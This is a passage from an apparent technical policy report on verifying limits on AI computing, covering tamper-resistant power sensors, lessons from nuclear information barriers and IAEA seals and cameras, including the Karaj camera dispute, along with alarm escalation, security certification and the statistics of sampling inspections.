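X-rays and electrical tests can also help find an unwanted part. X-rays show a board's wiring and can reveal components between its layers. Electrical tests can pick up changes in resistance, signal delay or power use. Many recent papers propose better versions of both methods. A 2025 review by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), tests the papers' claims against more than 50 real and proposed attacks on circuit boards.

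Most of those attacks succeeded because a cryptographic check was missing or faulty. If a processor verifies the signature on its firmware before running it, an implant that alters the firmware as it crosses the board achieves nothing, however small or well hidden it is. Microsoft's first Xbox console sent a secret key across the board unencrypted, and hackers repeatedly took control of it. The last version of its successor, the Xbox 360, corrected such mistakes, and none of the board attacks worked on it. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend starting with cryptography and using inspection to fill the gaps.

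The reviewers also found little evidence of how well inspection works. Few studies measured how much a realistic attack changes a board, and the reviewers knew of no comprehensive study of how much unaltered boards vary. Researchers mostly report which of their own test cases they caught, so their results can't be compared with one another or applied to the most sophisticated attacks a state could make. Visual and X-ray inspection also usually needs a trusted reference unit. If someone altered the whole production run, the reference will contain the same alteration, so every board will match it. Comparing units therefore works best when the verifier has built at least one itself, from parts it bought separately.

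Cryptography can't protect analogue parts such as the transducer and its wire, so inspection has to cover them. In a power sensor, these are the parts an attacker would most like to tamper with. There are few of them, and they are large enough for a technician to measure each one and compare it with the parts list.

On the digital side, good cryptography forces an attacker to target the chips themselves, whose features are between a hundred and a million times smaller than those on a circuit board. Most companies don't worry about attacks on chips, which would cost more than they gained. Harrison and colleagues accept that a system defending against a state needs protection at the chip level too.

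### Thirty years of information barriers

Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on a harder version of this problem since the late 1980s. A radiation measurement can show whether an object is a real warhead, but it also reveals how the warhead is built. Their answer is an information barrier, which *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* defines as hardware and software that lets only non-sensitive information out and ensures that this information accurately reflects the measurement. Inspectors typically see only a pass or a fail.

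Some barriers check attributes, such as whether the object contains at least an agreed mass of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a measurement of a warhead that the inspectors already trust, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. Kütt and Glaser built one of the systems below and review most of them in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019).

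| System | Method | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| CIVET, Brookhaven (late 1980s on) | Attributes | 16-bit Intel processor, custom software |
| AMS/IB, for a US–Russian–IAEA project | Six attributes | Five computers |
| TRIS, Sandia | Template | Two computers in one protective enclosure |
| UK–Norway Initiative (2007 on) | Attributes | Modern 8-bit microcontroller, published design |
| IBX II, Princeton (2019) | Template | Apple IIe home computer |
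| MIT and PNNL (2026) | Template | About 500 separate components, no software |

The UK–Norway Initiative was the first attempt by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them to develop an information barrier together. It produced two prototypes. One confirmed the presence of cobalt-60, which stood in for the material in a real weapon. The other was designed to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The partners published the software and circuit diagrams, but the device depended on a modern commercial microcontroller.

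Kütt and Glaser conclude that no barrier had yet satisfied both the host and the inspectors at once. The host would have to let the device measure a secret object, and the inspectors would have to trust the result. To trust it, they might need to examine the device afterwards, but a host would understandably refuse to hand back a device that had just measured its warhead.

#### The Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser's own barrier, IBX II, uses a 1970s processor, the MOS 6502, in a computer from the early 1980s. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a current processor, which leaves hardly any room for a hidden function. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip and reconstructed its whole circuit. It is implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw in it to defeat this kind of device, because nobody had thought of the device yet.

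The Princeton team added two circuit cards, one to power a standard gamma-ray detector and one to turn its pulses into numbers. The software takes up about 4,000 bytes. It records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 12 groups and compares the groups with the template:

χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² ÷ *T*,

where *M* is the measured count in a group and *T* is the template's. At the count rate expected in an inspection, this takes two to three minutes. The team made 150 measurements of a cobalt source that matched the template and 150 with a weak caesium source added. The two sets of results did not overlap.

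The experiment used small laboratory sources, but it shows that the old processor is fast enough, which was the main technical doubt. It does not show whether a given chip is an unaltered 6502. Factories still make the 6502, so a state could produce a modified one and print an old date on it. Kütt and Glaser suggest checking chips with X-ray microscopy or proving their age. The prototype's converter and high-voltage supply, which were bought from outside suppliers, would also need checking.

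#### No processor at all

Kowitt and colleagues eliminated the software. Their board, built by MIT and PNNL, has about 500 resistors, capacitors, transistors and similar parts, each big enough to X-ray, test electrically or cut open. A neutron beam passes through the object, and uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of certain energies. Slower neutrons arrive later, so the board can select an energy by counting only during a short, agreed time window. It uses one window for neutrons that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and another for neutrons it doesn't, and displays the totals on a row of lights. Only 15 of the parts carry the full, secret signal.

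The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a depleted uranium substitute, a difference of about six standard deviations. That result uses the two days when the neutron source was stable. On a less stable day, the raw counts varied by more than 15 per cent. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could substitute a doctored component during manufacture or shipping. They have not yet set out a certification procedure, and their claim covers only the board, not the detector, its power supply or the cables. Measuring something else requires changing the circuit by hand.

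The experiment had another safeguard, which doesn't depend on electronics. The host put a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam for both the template and the object under test. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* explains that inspectors can tell whether the two objects match, but learn at most the combined properties of object and foil. Even an instrument that leaked its data would therefore reveal little.

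Much of this could apply to a rack sensor. The analogue part could use common components, few enough to check one by one, and the part that handles the detailed power trace could be kept small. But a warhead inspection lasts minutes or hours, with both sides present, and a light can show the result. A sensor that runs unattended for months has to sign its readings, which requires a chip that can do cryptography.

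### Why a finished chip is so hard to check

An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. According to Harack and colleagues, no known technique can image them all without destroying the chip. A laboratory can photograph each layer and grind it off to reach the next, but this destroys the chip and cannot prove that another from the same batch is identical. Dismantling some units and using the rest therefore gives weaker assurance for chips than for boards, particularly if a single bad chip would be enough to undermine verification.

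Older chips with large features are easier to image, and laboratories can reliably image those with a single layer. However, even a perfect image may not reveal tampering. In a working paper for MIRI, Cankaya mentions a demonstration in which researchers altered a chip's behaviour by changing only the impurities that control how its silicon conducts. The components and layout stayed the same, and even an electron microscope would hardly have shown the change. This problem also affects the Apple IIe approach, since a chip can match the published 6502 circuit without being a genuine 6502. Cankaya quotes a review of the nuclear work that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system."

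### Building a chip that both sides can audit

If the parties can't check a chip after it is made, they can try to watch it being made. Harack and colleagues call this cooperative production. Engineers from both sides would agree on the design, follow it through the factory and keep track of the chips afterwards. FlexHEG needs a secure processor made this way, but the AI chip being checked can stay untrusted, so the parties only have to audit the smaller processor.

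The attraction is that both sides rely on one device, with no second machine whose readings could conflict with it. The device could run any agreed program, sign one set of readings and, in flexHEG's case, stop a forbidden computation as well as report it.

How much a chipmaker would have to reveal depends mainly on how advanced the chip must be. The leading factories and designers, such as TSMC and NVIDIA, would have to show rival states the trade secrets that keep them ahead. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from the firms and their governments. An older factory would expose fewer secrets, but its chips are slower. That is a handicap for a processor that has to keep up with an AI chip, though it hardly matters for a power sensor that produces 4,000 bytes a second. Harack and colleagues think that verification hardware separate from the AI chips might take as little as several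 months of focused work to design, build and install. That seems optimistic if it includes negotiating access to a factory. They also point out that work on the hardware that checked Soviet missiles under the 1987 INF Treaty began years before the treaty was signed.

Another weakness of an audited chip is that every sensor depends on it, so a flaw that one side hid from the other would compromise all the sensors at once.

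### Comparing the outputs of separate processors

Cankaya thinks researchers should largely stop trying to make general-purpose processors that two rival states can both trust. He proposes that each side supply its own. Both processors receive the same data and do the same calculation, and a result counts only if their answers match. To cheat unnoticed, an attacker would have to make both produce the same false answer.

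The only parts that both sides have to trust are the ones that carry data between the processors. An optical splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. Another optical part lets light through in only one direction, so a processor can receive data without sending anything back. Neither part contains logic that could hide a program. If a check would destroy a part, the parties can swap in a spare and send the original to a laboratory.

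Network taps already fit this scheme, because the prover can recompute every hash they send. Cankaya applies it more fully to the secure facility that examines samples of the prover's data. The facility would hold at least three computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, with different hardware and software so that they don't share the same flaws. Nothing would leave the facility unless their outputs matched. Rerunning AI work takes fast chips that no one can vouch for, so each side would use a small, simple processor to supervise them. This processor would give the fast chips the inputs but withhold the prover's claimed result, so that a compromised chip couldn't just repeat the answer it is supposed to check.

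The main advantage is speed, because the parties could buy existing equipment. Cankaya aims for a system that takes weeks or months to deploy and costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. He leaves some basic engineering questions open, including how to install each side's machines securely, how to power them and how to get data into the facility. Each side also has to secure its own processor against the other's hackers, which he admits is not easy.

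Any party can block a result by making its own machine give a different answer, which leaves the others with an unexplained fault instead of a finding. The calculation also has to come out exactly the same on every machine, which is easy for a hash but not for a measurement. If each side put its own converter on the same power cable, electrical noise would make their last digits differ, and a dishonest processor could hide a message in the difference. A rack sensor could avoid this by converting the signal once and sending the numbers through an optical splitter to both processors. The converter would then be the only chip that both sides had to trust, but it could be old and simple, and it would store no cryptographic key.

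The two approaches overlap, since Harack and colleagues also ask whether two or three independently designed, untrusted systems could do the job if the two sides cannot agree to trust any single piece of hardware. Duplicate processors look like the quicker choice for a power sensor, though the example hall would then need 2,002 processor modules instead of 1,001. An audited chip might replace them later if the parties found a factory that both could watch.

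With either approach, the sensor is in the prover's building. Even a processor that the verifier built itself spends months there, so it still needs either the guards and cameras that Cankaya assumes or an enclosure that can erase its key.

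## Installing, servicing and responding to alarms

A sensor that passed every check at the factory will spend years in a hall where technicians routinely replace chips, move cables and cut the power. Someone could tamper with the sensor during this work and make it look like maintenance. Nuclear inspectors have long had this problem with their seals and cameras, and their practice suggests rules about who may touch the equipment, in what order, and who must watch.

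### Baseline and installation

The verifier can recognise a change only if it knows the sensor's original condition. Before a sensor leaves joint custody, both sides should record its serial and seal numbers, photograph every surface, and note its clock error and its reading under a known load. Bernd Richter's *Containment and Surveillance – Status and Perspectives* explains that inspectors similarly archive a seal's data when they fit it and retrieve the data for comparison when they check it. A prover could gain by delaying this record, because any alteration it had already made would then count as normal. Both sides should sign the record and keep a copy, so that neither can edit it later.

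The prover's electricians will probably do the wiring, since the prover is responsible for safety on its site. They could clamp a sensor around the wrong cable by mistake or on purpose, and the two would look the same. So before the sensor is sealed, the electricians bring the rack from idle to full load while inspectors compare the sensor's reading with that of their own portable meter. The rack does no ordinary work until the seal is on. At half an hour per sensor, five teams working eight-hour days would need about 13 days for the example hall.

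### Status checks and visits

Between visits, the sensor reports its condition, including its battery voltage and temperature, so the verifier can arrange repairs promptly. A prover could cut the link, open the sensor and blame a broken network switch. The sensor should therefore keep recording during an outage and send its signed backlog afterwards, so no data is lost in a short outage. The parties also need a time limit on outages, perhaps 24 hours, after which the rack shuts down and an inspector comes.

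Some openings will be legitimate, and the inspector has to match each one with work that the prover declared beforehand. The inspector can't do this if the log is too small to record every opening. VACOSS, an older electronic seal that Sandia National Laboratories describes, could store only ten opening events, so after ten routine openings, another might leave no record or replace an earlier one. Limiting the number of openings between visits would prevent this.

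How often inspectors must visit depends partly on the data link. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) gives the agency's standard rule that equipment must be serviced at least every three months if it doesn't regularly send data to Vienna. Inspectors should choose which sensors to examine only after they arrive. A prover might break a seal just before a visit and call it an accident, to destroy evidence of an earlier opening. It should therefore have to report any broken seal within hours, and the verifier should treat the rack as unmonitored since the last check it passed.

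The IAEA removes most seals to check them. In 2009, its inspectors detached 19,662 seals for verification and checked 8,532 in place. According to Sandia, the agency used about 30,000 passive seals and 2,000 powered seals a year around 2006. About 18,000 of the passive seals were metal, which staff check in Vienna, and 12,000 were paper seals for jobs lasting a day or less.

A seal on its way to a laboratory needs protection too, since someone could swap it, or damage it and blame the damage on the journey. A custody record lists everyone who held the item, when they received it and which seal was on its container. Evidence was not always handled this carefully. Richter recalls that inspectors with early film cameras sometimes had to develop surveillance film in hotel bathtubs.

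### Overlapping cameras and seals

A seal can show that somebody opened a sensor, even if the lights were out at the time. A camera may show who it was and what they did, and may catch someone who knows how to defeat the seal. The camera has to take pictures often enough to catch the tampering, and inspectors want at least two images of any movement so that they can tell its direction. If removing a sensor from its cable takes at least ten minutes, a picture every four minutes would be enough.

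Reviewing the pictures is harder. Fifty cameras covering the example hall would take 18,000 pictures a day, or about 1.6 million between quarterly visits. Richter reports that keeping only pictures in which the scene changes can reduce the number by a factor of up to 20, which would leave about 80,000. The reduction would probably be smaller in a data hall, because technicians walk past all day. Sandia considers cameras most effective in storage areas, where there is little activity that an inspector could mistake for removal of material.

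The prover may want to use the same cameras for its own security. The IAEA's newer surveillance cameras have four separate channels, each with its own triggers and timing, so several parties can each have exclusive ownership of their own data. Operators sometimes agree to carry out safeguards tasks when no inspector is present. In a data hall, technicians could be allowed to open an outer cover under an electronic seal, but never the sensor itself.

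### Repair, replacement and removal

A repair gives someone a good reason to open the sensor, and the prover can cause the fault that makes the repair necessary. The simplest rule is that nobody repairs the sealed part on site. EOSS, the electronic seal that replaced VACOSS, keeps everything sensitive in an inner compartment and the batteries and connectors in an outer one. Its batteries last three years. With the same layout and battery life, the example hall would need about 330 battery changes a year, none of which would expose a signing key.

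If the inner part fails, inspectors should replace the whole sensor and send the old one to a laboratory. Suppose 2 per cent of the sensors fail each year, or about five a quarter. Twelve or more would fail by chance in only about one of every 180 quarters, so inspectors should investigate a cluster that large. The laboratory has to examine every failed sensor even when there is no cluster, because a prover that needed to alter only one could hide it among the usual five.

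While a sensor is being replaced, there may be a period when neither the old one nor the new one is working. Inspectors can avoid this gap by starting the new protection before ending the old. They did this in January 2022 at a workshop in Karaj, Iran, that made parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The IAEA (2022) reported that they sealed all the production machines before taking down the cameras. When Iran later moved the machines to Natanz, inspectors confirmed that the seals were still on. In April they installed cameras there, then removed the seals. The machines were therefore always under a seal, a camera or both. For a rack sensor, inspectors could clamp the new sensor around the cable and compare the two sensors' readings for a day before removing the old one.

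Before a sensor leaves for good, the verifier should cancel its key so that nobody can sign new readings with it. The prover will worry about what is in the sensor's memory. Iran and the IAEA dealt with this problem in September 2021 by keeping recordings in Iran under both sides' seals, according to the IAEA. Neither side could secretly open the recordings, but they stayed in the country being inspected.

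### When nobody can explain an alarm

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of ambiguous events. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

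The cause of a tamper alarm can be similarly unclear. Richter notes that seals and cameras are meant to detect anomalies, not diversions of nuclear material. In a data hall, the anomaly might come from an ageing part, a jolt from a technician, an attack by a third party, or tampering by the prover.

Frequent false alarms make it easier for a prover who has tampered with a sensor to dismiss the real alarm as another false one. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the prover will tamper with a sensor and set off its alarm. If the hall has one false alarm every two years, any given alarm has about a 9 per cent chance of being real. If it has 20 false alarms a year, the chance falls to about 0.25 per cent.

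Treating every alarm as cheating would be worse. Even with one false alarm every two years, an honest prover would have a 99 per cent chance of being falsely accused at least once within ten years. Few governments would stay in such an agreement, and hardly any would agree to host more sensors.

The parties can avoid much of this trouble by separating the loss of evidence from blame. If the verifier has no reliable readings from a rack for a week, it can assume that the rack ran at full speed and count that computing against the prover's allowance. At the earlier estimate of 129 days for 10²⁴ operations, one rack-week is about 5 × 10²² operations. Twenty such weeks in a year would slightly exceed the strictest proposed limit on training, but would be only about a tenth of a limit of 10²⁵. If inspectors replaced each sensor within a day, the total would fall to 1.6 × 10²³. A prover could use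 up such an allowance deliberately, so it has to be small compared with the amount of computing that matters.

### An escalation procedure

Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what happens next. They might handle an alarm in the example hall as follows, with illustrative time limits.

1. Within an hour, the prover shuts down the rack and leaves the sensor where it is, in view of a camera. Nobody touches it unless there is a danger to life.
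2. Within a day, both sides save the sensor's last messages. They also exchange hashes of their other records, such as feeder readings, door logs and maintenance schedules, before either sees what the other has. This stops either side from adjusting its records to fit the other's.
3. Within three days, the two sides compare the records themselves. A cooling failure should have affected the neighbouring sensors too. A false reading on several racks may have left a gap in the feeder total.
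4. Within a week, inspectors and the prover's engineers examine the sensor together and compare it with its baseline. They fit a replacement and put the old sensor in a container under both sides' seals.
5. Within a month, a laboratory takes the sensor apart with both sides present, alongside an untouched spare from the same batch.
6. At the deadline, a default conclusion applies. If the examination found an innocent cause, the case closes. If it found no cause, the parties record the alarm as unexplained and charge the lost time to the prover. If the prover refused access, or part of the sensor is missing, they treat the case as tampering unless the prover can show otherwise.

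The deadline and the default matter most, because otherwise a prover can delay without penalty while evidence disappears. The default also protects an honest prover, who knows that an unexplained fault will not lead to an accusation if it cooperates. But it is harsh on a prover whose sensor someone else destroyed, a possibility central to a long dispute over the IAEA's cameras at Karaj.

### The cameras at Karaj

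In February 2021, Iran stopped the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. It let the IAEA's cameras keep running, but the recordings were to stay in Iran until the deal was restored. On 23 June, an apparent sabotage attack hit the Karaj workshop. Iran blamed Israel and took down the four IAEA cameras there.

The IAEA asked on 9 July to see the cameras and asked again in August. Its inspectors first saw them on 4 September, 73 days after the attack. One camera was in pieces, one had severe damage and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered and sealed the storage media from three cameras without examining the contents. The recording unit and storage medium of the destroyed camera were missing.

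Iran said the sabotage had destroyed the records. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, doubted that the storage unit had simply vanished (Masterson 2022, *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*). In November, the IAEA noted that the remains included no fragments of the missing parts. That fits deliberate removal better than an explosion, but it proves little, because Iran had controlled the scene for ten weeks before any inspector saw the remains.

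In October, Iran also told the agency that it was investigating whether "terrorists" had used the cameras to launch the attack, and asked to examine them. Grossi rejected the theory, saying that the agency checked its commercially available cameras on delivery and kept them under continuity of knowledge afterwards. According to Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021), he added that the installed cameras could not transmit data. This made Iran's theory less plausible, but also meant that no copy of the recordings existed in Vienna.

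Grossi offered to let Iranian officials inspect the cameras with IAEA inspectors present. Meanwhile, Iran let inspectors service equipment elsewhere but turned them away from the workshop in September and twice in October. The United States then threatened to call a special meeting of the agency's board if the dispute continued into the new year. On 15 December, Iran and the IAEA agreed that Iran would examine a sample camera in front of inspectors and that the agency would install new cameras by the end of the month. Grossi told Iran International that other countries also routinely checked cameras before installation. Agreeing on the terms of these checks before installing the first camera might have prevented part of the dispute.

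The new cameras could not show what had happened during the six months when the workshop had none. Masterson cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the workshop had resumed work in August and made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges. In 2022, the IAEA could say only that it was "not certain" that the workshop had made no parts during that time. It therefore didn't know how many parts Iran had made there or where they had gone.

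Even the recordings that survived were of little use to the agency while they stayed sealed in Iran. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the IAEA removed the rest of its equipment for monitoring the nuclear deal, including 27 cameras (IAEA, 2022). Three years later, it concluded that it would not be able to restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges (IAEA, 2025).

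### Iran in late 2026 and the problem of lost data

The gap has since extended to the uranium itself. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and by November 2026 Iran still had not let inspectors return to any of them. The agency's last estimate before the attacks was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, so by then they had missed about 17 checks. The agency also did not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

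Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in September 2026. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes it as the only site they had inspected since the 2025 war. This conflicts with Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025), which reports visits to some of the 13 facilities not affected by the attacks.

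Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed under the threat of further attacks. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that they were blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Seals and cameras could not have settled this dispute, because everyone knew why the monitoring had stopped.

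A broken camera can show that something happened to it, but not what it would have recorded. The verifier of a data hall therefore needs copies of its records outside the building. Signed readings can be sent out every minute. The raw power samples from all the sensors come to about 2.4 terabytes a week, which a courier could carry to a third country on one hard drive. If the samples were encrypted with a key split between the two sides, neither could read them alone.

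Copies do not help if the sensor was off or someone had removed it. The verifier then has to establish a new baseline, which is harder for computing than for uranium. Inspectors who regain access to a uranium store can weigh and measure what is there. A secret training run may leave behind only a model, which the prover can copy to another site and delete from the hall before inspectors return.

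## Testing the design and estimating the assurance it gives

If someone defeats a sensor, nobody can later recover the readings it didn't take, so the parties should find out how the design can be defeated before they install 1,001 copies of it. Tests on samples can show how long a particular attack takes and how often inspectors notice the result. Because these tests can't account for methods that a state's laboratories have kept secret, any figure for the assurance a sensor gives is partly a judgement.

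### Attacks by independent teams

The most direct test is to pay skilled people to defeat samples of the design. They need what the prover would have: the full drawings, enough sensors to ruin a few, a good laboratory and several months. The builders shouldn't choose the attacks, because they will tend to try the ones they designed against. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a programme in which Lucid, a start-up, builds and repairs the equipment. The government-funded research institute that hosts it writes the attack plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance. The two will publish the results, including the failures, under rules they agree before testing begins.

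In vulnerability reviews, nuclear inspectorates have outside specialists try to defeat a new seal or camera before inspectors rely on it. The findings usually stay confidential, which makes sense when the host doesn't know the equipment's details. But in an AI agreement, the prover would have the drawings and could find the same flaws on its own replicas.

Public contests attract more attackers. *Part II: Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites one that Raspberry Pi held for its RP2350 microcontroller, a cheap chip with security features. The company offered a prize for extracting a secret stored in the chip, and several teams succeeded using different methods. Raspberry Pi could correct the flaws in a later version. If a flaw in a rack sensor were found after installation, the parties might have to replace every unit, so a contest should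 be held before the sensors are installed.

Teams from the states themselves would have the most skill, but they would also have a reason to hide the flaws they found. Each state would host sensors as well as rely on them, and it could use a flaw that only its own experts knew about to cheat at home. Independent teams don't have this motive, but they may not be skilled enough. Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026), argues that attack tests of this equipment need the experience of a national cyber agency. Milton runs Amodo, a British company that develops the equipment, and would like the UK government to take part. His point still seems right, and it means that if a private team finds no flaws, that is only weak evidence that a state couldn't defeat the sensors.

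### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

A certificate shows that an accredited laboratory tested a product against a published standard. FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for cryptographic modules, has four security levels and takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Opaque casing, with seals, coatings or locks that show tampering |
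| 3 | Strong casing; opening a cover erases the keys; protection or testing against abnormal temperatures and voltages |
| 4 | Envelope that detects penetration from any side and erases the keys; active protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages |

A rack sensor with a sealed lid would roughly correspond to Level 2, and one with a self-monitoring enclosure to Level 4. The laboratory also grades the module in other areas, such as its software and its handling of keys. The overall level is the lowest grade in any area, so a verifier should ask for the physical grade separately.

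The laboratory works through a fixed list of requirements. This makes results comparable between laboratories, but an attack that the standard's writers didn't think of may never be tested. There is also little experience with Level 4, the highest level, because very few devices have reached it. The makers of those devices don't disclose the protective features, which Petrie and Aarne attribute to a habit of relying on secrecy. Two rival states can't rely on secrecy in this way, because both have to approve the same design.

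### Scoring attacks under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products. Its evaluators look for ways to defeat a product and estimate how much effort each attack would take by scoring it on five factors.

| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (a day or less) | 19 (more than six months) |
| Skill | 0 (layman) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
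| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (secrets that very few people know) |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several kinds of custom-built equipment) |

To pass at the highest of the scheme's five levels of vulnerability analysis, every practicable attack on a product must score at least 25. Suppose that experts in several fields could defeat a rack sensor in three months with one kind of custom-built equipment. The time scores 10, the skill 8 and the equipment 7. The prover hosts the sensor and has its drawings, so access and knowledge score nothing. The total is 25, so the sensor could pass at the highest level even though the evaluators knew about this attack. A state could easily spare one team for three months, and one falsified sensor can hide a rack until someone notices.

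If the design were a closely guarded secret, the same attack would score 36, which is 11 points higher. A jointly designed sensor can't get those points, so its certificate would have to depend on the strength of the enclosure alone.

European evaluators of smart cards score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it, a distinction that would also be useful to verifiers. A prover that wants to hide one rack spends most of its effort finding the attack, while one that wants to hide 100 has to repeat it 100 times. A method that takes six months to develop and ten minutes to repeat is a greater threat than one that takes a month each time, although a single combined score might rank it as the lesser one.

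Neither scheme normally tests whether the input to the device is accurate. Lorry drivers used magnets to falsify readings from digital tachographs that had passed a security evaluation, and household meters with valid certificates misread distorted currents. A certified rack sensor clamped around the wrong cable would still put valid signatures on its false readings. The certificate also doesn't cover the installers, the inspectors who examine the seals, or software added later, which is what failed in the best-known commercial security module. The verifier needs a separate test of the whole installation, with real loads on real racks and inspectors who don't know which sensors have been altered.

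The security features already inside AI chips have a larger gap. Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that confidential computing, which protects data while a processor works on it, generally treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. Its designers were thinking of cloud computing, where customers never touch the machine. Under a verification agreement, the inspected party has the most to gain from an attack, and it has physical access to the chips because it owns the building.

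### How many sensors to inspect

Once the sensors are installed, the verifier's main check is to open some of them at random. Let *p* be the share of sensors that the prover has altered and *q* the chance that an inspection of an altered sensor reveals the alteration. A randomly chosen sensor is altered with probability *p*, so one inspection finds tampering with probability *pq* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *pq*. If the inspections are independent, all *n* of them find nothing with probability (1 − *pq*)^*n*. The chance of at least one discovery is therefore

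1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*.

Suppose the prover has altered 50 of the 1,000 rack sensors (5 per cent) in the example hall. If inspection never misses an alteration, 60 inspections have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If inspection misses half of them, the chance falls to 78 per cent.

The formula assumes that an inspector might pick the same sensor twice. A real inspector wouldn't, and every intact sensor that comes out of the pool makes the next pick slightly more likely to be an altered one. The difference is small for 60 inspections but matters for larger samples. With ten altered sensors and perfect inspection, the formula calls for 299 inspections to reach 95 per cent. Without repeats, the chance that all ten escape a sample of *n* is

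(1,000 − *n*)/1,000 × (999 − *n*)/999 × … × (991 − *n*)/991,

which falls below 5 per cent at 258 inspections.

| Altered sensors | Inspections for a 95% chance if *q* = 1 | If *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57 | about 115 |
| 10 | 258 | about 520 |
| 1 | 950 | Impossible; inspecting all 1,000 gives 50% |

Halving *q* roughly doubles the number of inspections needed for the same chance of detection, until every sensor is being inspected. The earlier estimate that 200 inspections would give a 20 per cent chance of catching one altered sensor assumed that inspectors never miss an alteration in a sensor they inspect. At a *q* of 0.5, the same chance would require 400 inspections.

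The verifier can estimate *q*, the probability that inspectors detect an altered sensor, with a blind trial in which a separate team alters some sensors and mixes them with untouched ones. If the inspectors find all 30 of 30 altered sensors, the verifier can be fairly confident that *q* is above 0.9, because a *q* of 0.9 would produce that result only about 4 per cent of the time. To show with similar confidence that *q* is above 0.99, the inspectors would have to find 299 out of 299. They also have to accept most of the untouched sensors, since rejecting every sensor would catch all the altered ones too.

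These results apply only to the kinds of alteration that the trial team used. A *q* of 0.5 might mean that inspectors overlook a visible scratch half the time. Inspecting more sensors then helps, and 60 inspections give the 78 per cent chance of a discovery calculated above. A *q* of 0.5 might instead mean that the verifier sees a 50 per cent chance that the prover has a method its inspectors can never detect. Then either every altered sensor looks intact or the inspectors can recognise them all, so the chance of a discovery from 60 inspections is half of 95 per cent, or about 48 per cent. Even opening all 1,000 sensors would raise it only to 50 per cent. To raise it further, the verifier would need a different kind of examination, such as sending some sensors to a laboratory.

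Sampling can also reduce the work of checking data. Petrie and Aarne suggest a scheme for traffic between AI chips in which every block of data appears to carry a signature, but only some signatures are real. The sender and the receiver share a secret schedule of the real ones, and the receiver checks a random selection of those. If one signature in 100 were real and the receiver checked one in ten of the real ones, it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of detecting each altered block. Someone who altered 3,000 blocks would have a 95 per cent chance of being caught, but someone who needed to alter only one would almost certainly escape. Petrie and Aarne concede that this uncertainty makes the scheme's guarantees much harder to reason about. A power sensor doesn't need such a scheme, because it sends so little data that it can sign all of it.

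### Why layers can't simply be multiplied

Suppose an enclosure alarm and a camera each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If the misses are independent, both miss together only 1 per cent of the time. But now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the prover has recruited an insider who can switch off the alarm and edit the camera's pictures. The two layers then fail together with probability

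0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6 per cent,

six times the earlier figure. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. One of their standard models uses *Q* for each layer's total chance of failing and β for the share of failures that come from a shared cause. Two similar layers then fail together with probability of about

β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]².

If the 10 per cent already includes the insider, β is one half and the result is 5.25 per cent, almost all of it from the first term.

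Adding a third layer that the same insider controls lowers the joint failure rate only from 6 per cent to 5.1 per cent. A third layer that misses as often but that the insider does not control would lower it to 0.6 per cent. The verifier should therefore choose its next layer mainly for how little it has in common with the others.

If the rack sensors and the feeder sensor in the example hall came from one factory and ran the same firmware, a single planted flaw could make all of them read low together, and the totals would still agree. Buying the feeder sensor from a different supplier, with a different type of transducer, would remove much of that risk. The same staff also shouldn't review both the camera pictures and the tamper logs.

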